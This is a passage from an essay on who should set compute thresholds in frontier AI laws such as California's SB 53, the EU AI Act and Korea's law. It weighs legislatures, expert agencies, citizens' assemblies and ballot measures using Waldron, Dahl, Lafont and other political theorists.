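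An elected legislature can answer both questions. The citizen had the same say as everyone else in choosing its members. Those members decide by majority vote, which favours neither side in advance and gives each opinion the most weight it can have if all are to count equally. Because voters choose members by majority and members choose laws by majority, the result approximates a vote of the whole public. Waldron claims that real legislatures do this better than nine unelected judges, who also decide by majority, but not that they do it perfectly.

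A Californian who thinks SB 53's threshold of 10^26 is far too high can be told that her own senator voted on the bill, which was about frontier AI. The equivalent answer is weaker for a European, because members of Parliament voted on 10^25 as one detail of the whole AI Act. In Korea, elected members created the safety duty, but a ministry decided whom it covers.

Waldron's argument is less decisive when the alternative to a legislature is an elected governor or president. In *Representative Lawmaking*, he concedes that a president also has democratic credentials, so elections alone cannot explain what makes a legislature special. He adds that legislatures are large and that everyone knows they exist to make law. Members may still bargain in back rooms, but the public knows that they are bargaining about legislation. By that standard the European talks of December 2023 were open, though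 this was little use to people who did not know that a compute threshold was under discussion. Waldron also allows that the public may recognise executive agencies as rule-makers. His case against judges is therefore much stronger than any he makes against a ministry or an agency.

Gjesdal, in *Rights, Minipublics, and Judicial Review*, argues that political parties matter to Waldron's case even under the favourable conditions he assumes. If legislators follow their party instead of their own judgement or their voters, two rounds of majority voting no longer approximate a vote of the public. The objection has little force for the three American laws so far. Illinois's House passed SB 315 unanimously, and the state legislators who asked Congress not to freeze state AI laws came almost equally from both parties.

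### Dahl's case against guardians

Robert Dahl, an American political scientist, challenged the opposite view, which he called guardianship. It goes back to Plato and holds that a small group with superior knowledge and virtue should rule. In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture drawn from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, Dahl (1985) tests the idea on nuclear weapons policy, which seemed its best case because few policies were as technical and none could kill as many people.

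Dahl replied that the main decisions about nuclear weapons were moral, such as whether a state may risk a nuclear war to deter one, which targets it may attack, and whether surrender would ever be better than fighting on. Physicists and generals have no special competence in such questions, and Dahl suspected that their work might even dull their moral sense.

He also denied that experts have a special answer to questions of risk. In an example he takes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, a new flu will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme would save 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise would save nobody. Both save 200 people on average, so we cannot choose between them by comparing averages. Most people preferred the first programme when they read this description, but the second when they read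 a logically equivalent one. Sophisticated respondents switched as readily as naive ones.

A low compute threshold imposes a definite burden on developers of harmless models in exchange for an uncertain reduction in the chance of disaster. An engineer can estimate both, but has no more authority than any other citizen to decide how large a burden is justified.

Experts also make factual mistakes, often because of their assumptions about how the world works. American planners fitted missiles with several separately aimed warheads, though many critics, reasoning from common sense, predicted that this would go wrong. The Soviet Union did the same with its own missiles, which made arms control harder. By the time Dahl was writing, the Pentagon was suggesting that both sides return to single warheads.

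In *The democracy and substantive justice*, Shaveko rejects Dahl's reasoning. He argues that governing takes virtues and skills that some people have more of than others, and he even questions universal suffrage. The premise is plausible, but it leaves open who should identify the better-qualified people. If the public cannot judge risks, it is unclear why it should trust a self-appointed group to do so.

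Dahl's argument concerns guardians who would hold power permanently, so that the people could take it back only by revolution. He expressly set aside the ordinary case in which elected politicians delegate authority to officials and can withdraw it. South Korea's ministry is not a guardian in his sense, because the Assembly can amend the Act at any time. Developers who set their own danger thresholds under SB 53 are not guardians either, because the legislature can change that law too. Until it does, however, they make the kind of moral choice that Dahl wanted to keep from experts.

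One of Dahl's arguments applies poorly to catastrophic risk. He wrote that a people who can make mistakes can also learn from them, and that rule by experts would stunt this moral growth. If a legislature sets a threshold too low, it can learn this from companies' complaints, but it might learn that a threshold was too high only after many people had died. This is a reason for whoever sets the threshold to be cautious, and it applies to nuclear weapons as much as to AI.

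### Can legislators judge a FLOP figure?

Even if the moral choice belongs to the public, someone has to know what 10^26 operations means. Few legislators could say which models exceed that threshold, and few voters have heard of it. *The Possibility of Democratic Participation* notes that citizens are often ignorant of politics and links this to the division of labour in society. Nurses and lorry drivers, for example, have good reason not to study training runs.

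Waldron mentions the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. It implies that when members of a large legislature vote independently, the majority is more likely to be right than any one member if each does better than chance, and less likely if each does worse. Suppose 101 members are voting on which of two thresholds is better. If each has a 55 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time. If each has only a 45 per cent chance, the majority will be right about 16 per cent of the time.

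The theorem also requires members to judge independently. Three state legislatures adopted the 10^26 threshold from President Biden's executive order, so the theorem adds almost nothing to the case for that threshold.

Legislators can handle the subject. The California committee that examined SB 1047 worked out how few tokens it took to change a model's behaviour, and saw that the fine-tuning threshold might be in the wrong place. Specialists have also made mistakes. One think tank read Korea's total of 10^26 operations as a rate per second. The main thing legislators lacked was the question in a form they could answer. A member who has no view on 10^25 versus 10^26 may have a firm one on whether the law should cover models already in public use. Staff could list the models above each threshold, note how uncertain the list is, and explain what the law would require of the models' developers.

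In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, the philosopher Cristina Lafont distinguishes political, reflective and informational senses of "blind deference" to separate acceptable reliance on experts from the unacceptable kind. A voter who accepts Epoch AI's count of models above 10^25 relies on others for information, as everyone does when taking medicine. Her deference is more serious if she has no way to influence or contest what the threshold is for. Lafont uses the term "expertocratic shortcut" for theorists' attempts to get better decisions by having the public defer in this way.

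### Good results and people outside the electorate

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, distinguishes two sources of democratic authority, input and output. In the input view, laws bind people because they express the people's own preferences. In the output view, laws bind people because they serve the common interest, by solving problems that individuals and markets cannot solve and by protecting minorities from abuse. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, adds "throughput", meaning how efficient, accountable and open the process between input and output is.

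South Korea's ministry did well on openness, but the duty it then announced applied to no system in the world. California's legislature passed SB 53 by large majorities after a public expert review, but if Epoch's estimate for GPT-5 is right, the law's compute threshold would have missed the most capable model at the time.

Officials can show that a compute threshold covers the models they meant to cover, but they cannot yet show that it has prevented anything. A year without a catastrophe is to be expected with a well-chosen threshold, but it is also quite likely with a badly chosen one or none. Advocates of expert rule therefore cannot yet point to good results to make up for the lack of a vote. For now, a threshold's authority has to rest mainly on who chose it and how openly they did so.

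Neither source of authority extends to people who live elsewhere. Scharpf's example is the German central bank, whose interest rates could put French workers out of a job although nobody in France had voted for those rates. *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* makes the same objection to national control of nuclear weapons, arguing that it cannot be democratic because it leaves out most of the people whom their use would affect.

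Both rest on the all-affected principle, which holds that if a decision affects you, you should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, attribute its appeal to its simplicity. But whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who may vote. To avoid this circularity, Robert Goodin's 2007 article, *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, included everyone whom any possible decision on any possible agenda could affect, which, taken literally, gives nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything.

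A model trained in San Francisco could harm a woman in Jakarta, so on Goodin's reading she should have a say on California's threshold of 10^26 operations. But no legislature, agency or ballot measure in California would give her one, so the principle cannot show that some other national body should replace the legislature.

Electorates seem more willing to restrain other people's companies than their own, which helps predict which way a legislature will err. Californians receive much of the tax revenue and many of the jobs that frontier AI creates, while people everywhere share the danger, so California's legislators have some reason to ask less of developers than the rest of the world would. Europe had almost no frontier developers in 2023 and could set a lower threshold with little effect on its own companies. France asked for a review of the threshold once Mistral had apparently passed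 it.

A larger electorate would reduce this bias, but Scharpf warns that it creates other problems. A single rule fits local preferences less well, and people accept being outvoted only if they trust the majority to care about them too. Americans or Europeans may trust one another that far, at least on some subjects. That trust does not exist worldwide, so even if somebody could organise a global vote on a compute threshold, it would be hard to get people to obey the result. Goodin himself considered more modest remedies, such as limiting what a state may do to outsiders or making it compensate them.

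### Agencies, lotteries and ballot measures

Waldron treats legitimacy as a comparison, so the legislature's faults count against it only if some other available body would do better.

| Body | Whom it represents | Who is answerable | Expertise | Power to bind companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elected legislature | Voters in its territory | Members, at the next election | Depends on staff and witnesses | Yes |
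| Expert agency | Nobody directly | Its heads, to elected politicians and the courts | High, if it can hire the right people | Yes, within its statute |
| Citizens' assembly chosen by lot | A small sample of the population | Nobody, once the members go home | Members learn from invited experts | Only if a statute or constitution grants it |
| Ballot measure | Everyone who votes | Nobody in particular | Depends on drafters and campaigns | Yes |

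Agencies have the clearest advantage in expertise, and American nuclear regulation shows both what they can do with it and where it runs out. Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to ensure "adequate protection" of the public without saying how much protection that was. In 1986 the commission set a goal that a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1 per cent to a nearby resident's risk of dying promptly in an accident. With an ordinary accident risk of about 5 in 10,000 a year, that comes to

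0.001 × 5 × 10^-4 = 5 × 10^-7,

or one chance in two million. Engineers can calculate whether a reactor meets the goal. Nothing in engineering says that it should be 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent. The commission's members, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent, made that choice, and Congress could have overruled it. This is better than having no limit, and better than what any legislature has yet done for AI, but hardly any of the people who live near reactors know who decided how much danger they should accept.

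Unlike elected legislators, members of a citizens' assembly don't have to finance a campaign or defend a seat. *Reimagining Democracy for AI* describes how these assemblies work. A lottery gives everyone a roughly equal chance of selection. The 40 to 800 people chosen are paid for their time, often 40 hours or more, and discuss the subject with one another, with experts and with interested groups.

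Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, would go furthest. In her new book, quoted in *The Nation (2026)*, she writes that "electoral democracy is beyond repair" and urges citizens to rule directly. She, Andrew Sorota and Audrey Tang had earlier proposed in *Fortune (2023)* a global assembly on AI alongside local ones. Their precedent was the EU's Conference on the Future of Europe, which combined four panels of 200 randomly chosen citizens with an online platform that drew 5 million visitors. Of the bodies compared here, only a global assembly could include the woman in Jakarta, though only by chance. The biographical note in *From citizen-consumers to citizen-legislators* says that Landemore worked on the governance of a French citizens' convention and advised an OpenAI programme on democratic input.

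Lafont (2017) accepts such assemblies but argues, in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory*, that giving them the power to decide would make the political system as a whole less legitimate. People outside the assembly would have to obey strangers whom they did not choose and cannot remove. This problem gets worse the better the assembly works, because what its members learn changes their minds while everyone else's stay the same.

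Waldron's imaginary citizen would also ask a randomly selected assembly her two questions: why these people should decide, and why a majority of them should bind her. The assembly can answer the first by saying that she had the same chance of selection as anyone else, but its answer to the second is less convincing. In a random sample of 200, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way, so a vote of 55 to 45 per cent for a lower threshold would not reliably show that most citizens would agree after the same discussion. Increasing the sample to 800 cuts the margin to about 3.5 points. An election has no such sampling error, because every voter can take part.

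Actual citizens' assemblies have so far dealt with broader questions. Participants in a 2025 assembly settled on five major issues, each with two objectives and a set of proposals, some of them for politicians (EPFL, 2025). They warned that AI might be developing too fast for politics and called for action without delay. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a 2026 report that recommended an assembly for Scotland or the UK, after a day-long meeting of interested parties. No well-known assembly has considered a compute threshold, so we can only guess how citizens would handle one.

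Ballot measures are the most direct response to the objection of Waldron's citizen, because she votes on the law herself. But they are poorly suited to setting a compute threshold, which goes out of date quickly. In California, the legislature can amend a statute passed by voters only if the measure allows it or voters approve the change. If voters had enacted the threshold of 10^26 operations this way, revising it could have required another statewide vote.

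Proposition 65, which California's voters passed in 1986, partly avoided the need for voters to set technical limits themselves. It requires businesses to warn people about chemicals that cause cancer or birth defects. It exempted exposures that pose "no significant risk" of cancer and left officials to define the term, rather than listing safe doses. They set the limit at one extra case among 100,000 people exposed over a lifetime. For birth defects, the measure exempted an exposure only if one 1,000 times higher would have no observable effect. Voters could approve that margin of safety without knowing any toxicology. The legislature could amend the measure by a two-thirds vote if the change furthered the measure's purposes.

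Scholars in a different tradition, responsible innovation, object to treating any of these procedures as sufficient. In *Developing a Framework for Responsible Innovation* (2013), Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten wanted researchers and funders to anticipate consequences, examine their own assumptions, include the public, and change course in response. They wanted the public included while people could still question what a technology is for, well before a parliament votes on it.

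The main case was a British project on cooling the climate, which planned to test a balloon and a kilometre-long hose by spraying water. The funders asked an independent panel to review the plan, and the panel wanted more work on the project's purposes and the public's views before the test went ahead. The spray itself would have been harmless, but the panel had reason to ask what the test would lead to. The researchers postponed the test and later cancelled it, partly because of a patent dispute.

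By this standard, all the compute laws came late. The public could comment on Korea's 10^26 threshold and on the draft by California's experts, but not on any developer's decision to train larger models. However, Stilgoe and his colleagues do not show how a public discussion would bind a company that disliked the outcome. The British funders could withhold their money, but a frontier developer with private investors can ignore a panel unless a law requires it to comply, so a legislature would still have to act.

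### Dividing the decision

Several of these writers propose some division of labour. Dahl wanted experts to be governed rather than to govern. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* proposes that citizens state their values at the start and later review whether institutions have honoured them, while the institutions handle technical work, sensitive information and emergencies.

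For compute thresholds, a legislature would decide which harms are intolerable, how much risk of them to accept, and which official or company is responsible for a failure. Experts would turn those decisions into triggers that a developer can measure. A statute might, for instance, set the highest acceptable yearly chance of a model helping to kill 50 people, and require that the law apply before training ends to any developer likely to exceed it. Scientists could then decide whether training compute gives enough warning, where to set the threshold, and which tests should follow. If compute stopped being useful, they could propose another measure without reopening the legislature's decisions about harm and risk.

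No existing law divides the work this way. The American states nearly did the reverse. They fixed the compute threshold and left companies to judge how much risk is acceptable. The EU comes closest, because its statute targets the most advanced models and lets the Commission adjust the threshold to match. But it also leaves the judgment of acceptable risk largely to developers.

Choosing a trigger also involves values, so the division is less clear than it sounds. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that because evidence is never complete, a scientist has to decide when it is strong enough, and that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more certainty that a drug is free of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

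An invented example shows how this works for compute. Suppose that 5 of 50 models are dangerous. A threshold of 10^26 would cover 6 models, including 3 of the dangerous ones. A threshold of 10^25 would cover 30, including all 5. Lowering the threshold catches 2 more dangerous models and puts duties on 22 more harmless ones. It is worth doing if

2 × H > 22 × D,

where H is the harm avoided by covering a dangerous model and D is the cost of the duties for a harmless one. The threshold should therefore come down if H is more than 11 times D. Experts can estimate how many models fall on each side. But H includes the value of human lives, and an expert who simply recommends 10^26 has taken a position on that, perhaps without noticing. The Korean ministry's choice between 10^25 and 10^26 was of this kind, and so was the decision of California's officials that one cancer in 100,000 is not significant.

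The philosopher Richard Jeffrey answered Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not decide such things, because they can report how probable each outcome is and let others choose. An agency could likewise publish what it expects to catch and miss at several thresholds, and let the legislature pick one. Rudner had already replied that settling on a probability is itself a judgement about evidence. He was right, but outsiders can follow a dispute over whether a threshold misses two dangerous models or three much more easily than a dispute over an unexplained power of ten.

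Legislators could also tell the experts in advance how to weigh the two kinds of error. Criminal lawyers have long said that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, and people can agree or disagree with that without understanding fingerprint evidence. A statute could limit how many more harmless models the threshold may cover for each additional dangerous one. In the example, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would cover 11 more harmless models for each additional dangerous one, so the experts would leave it at 10^26 if the limit were 10 and lower it if the limit were 20.

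Even if legislators told experts how many unnecessary audits to accept for each dangerous model caught, the experts would still have to decide what counts as dangerous and which tests to believe. A citizens' assembly could examine those choices and publish its view before the legislature votes. Lafont's objection allows this because the assembly would inform the public debate without replacing it. Getting legislators to give the instruction may be harder. A legislator who votes to accept at most ten unnecessary audits per dangerous model may have to defend that figure after a disaster. Voting for a threshold of 10^26 operations involves a similar trade-off, but few constituents would know to ask about it.
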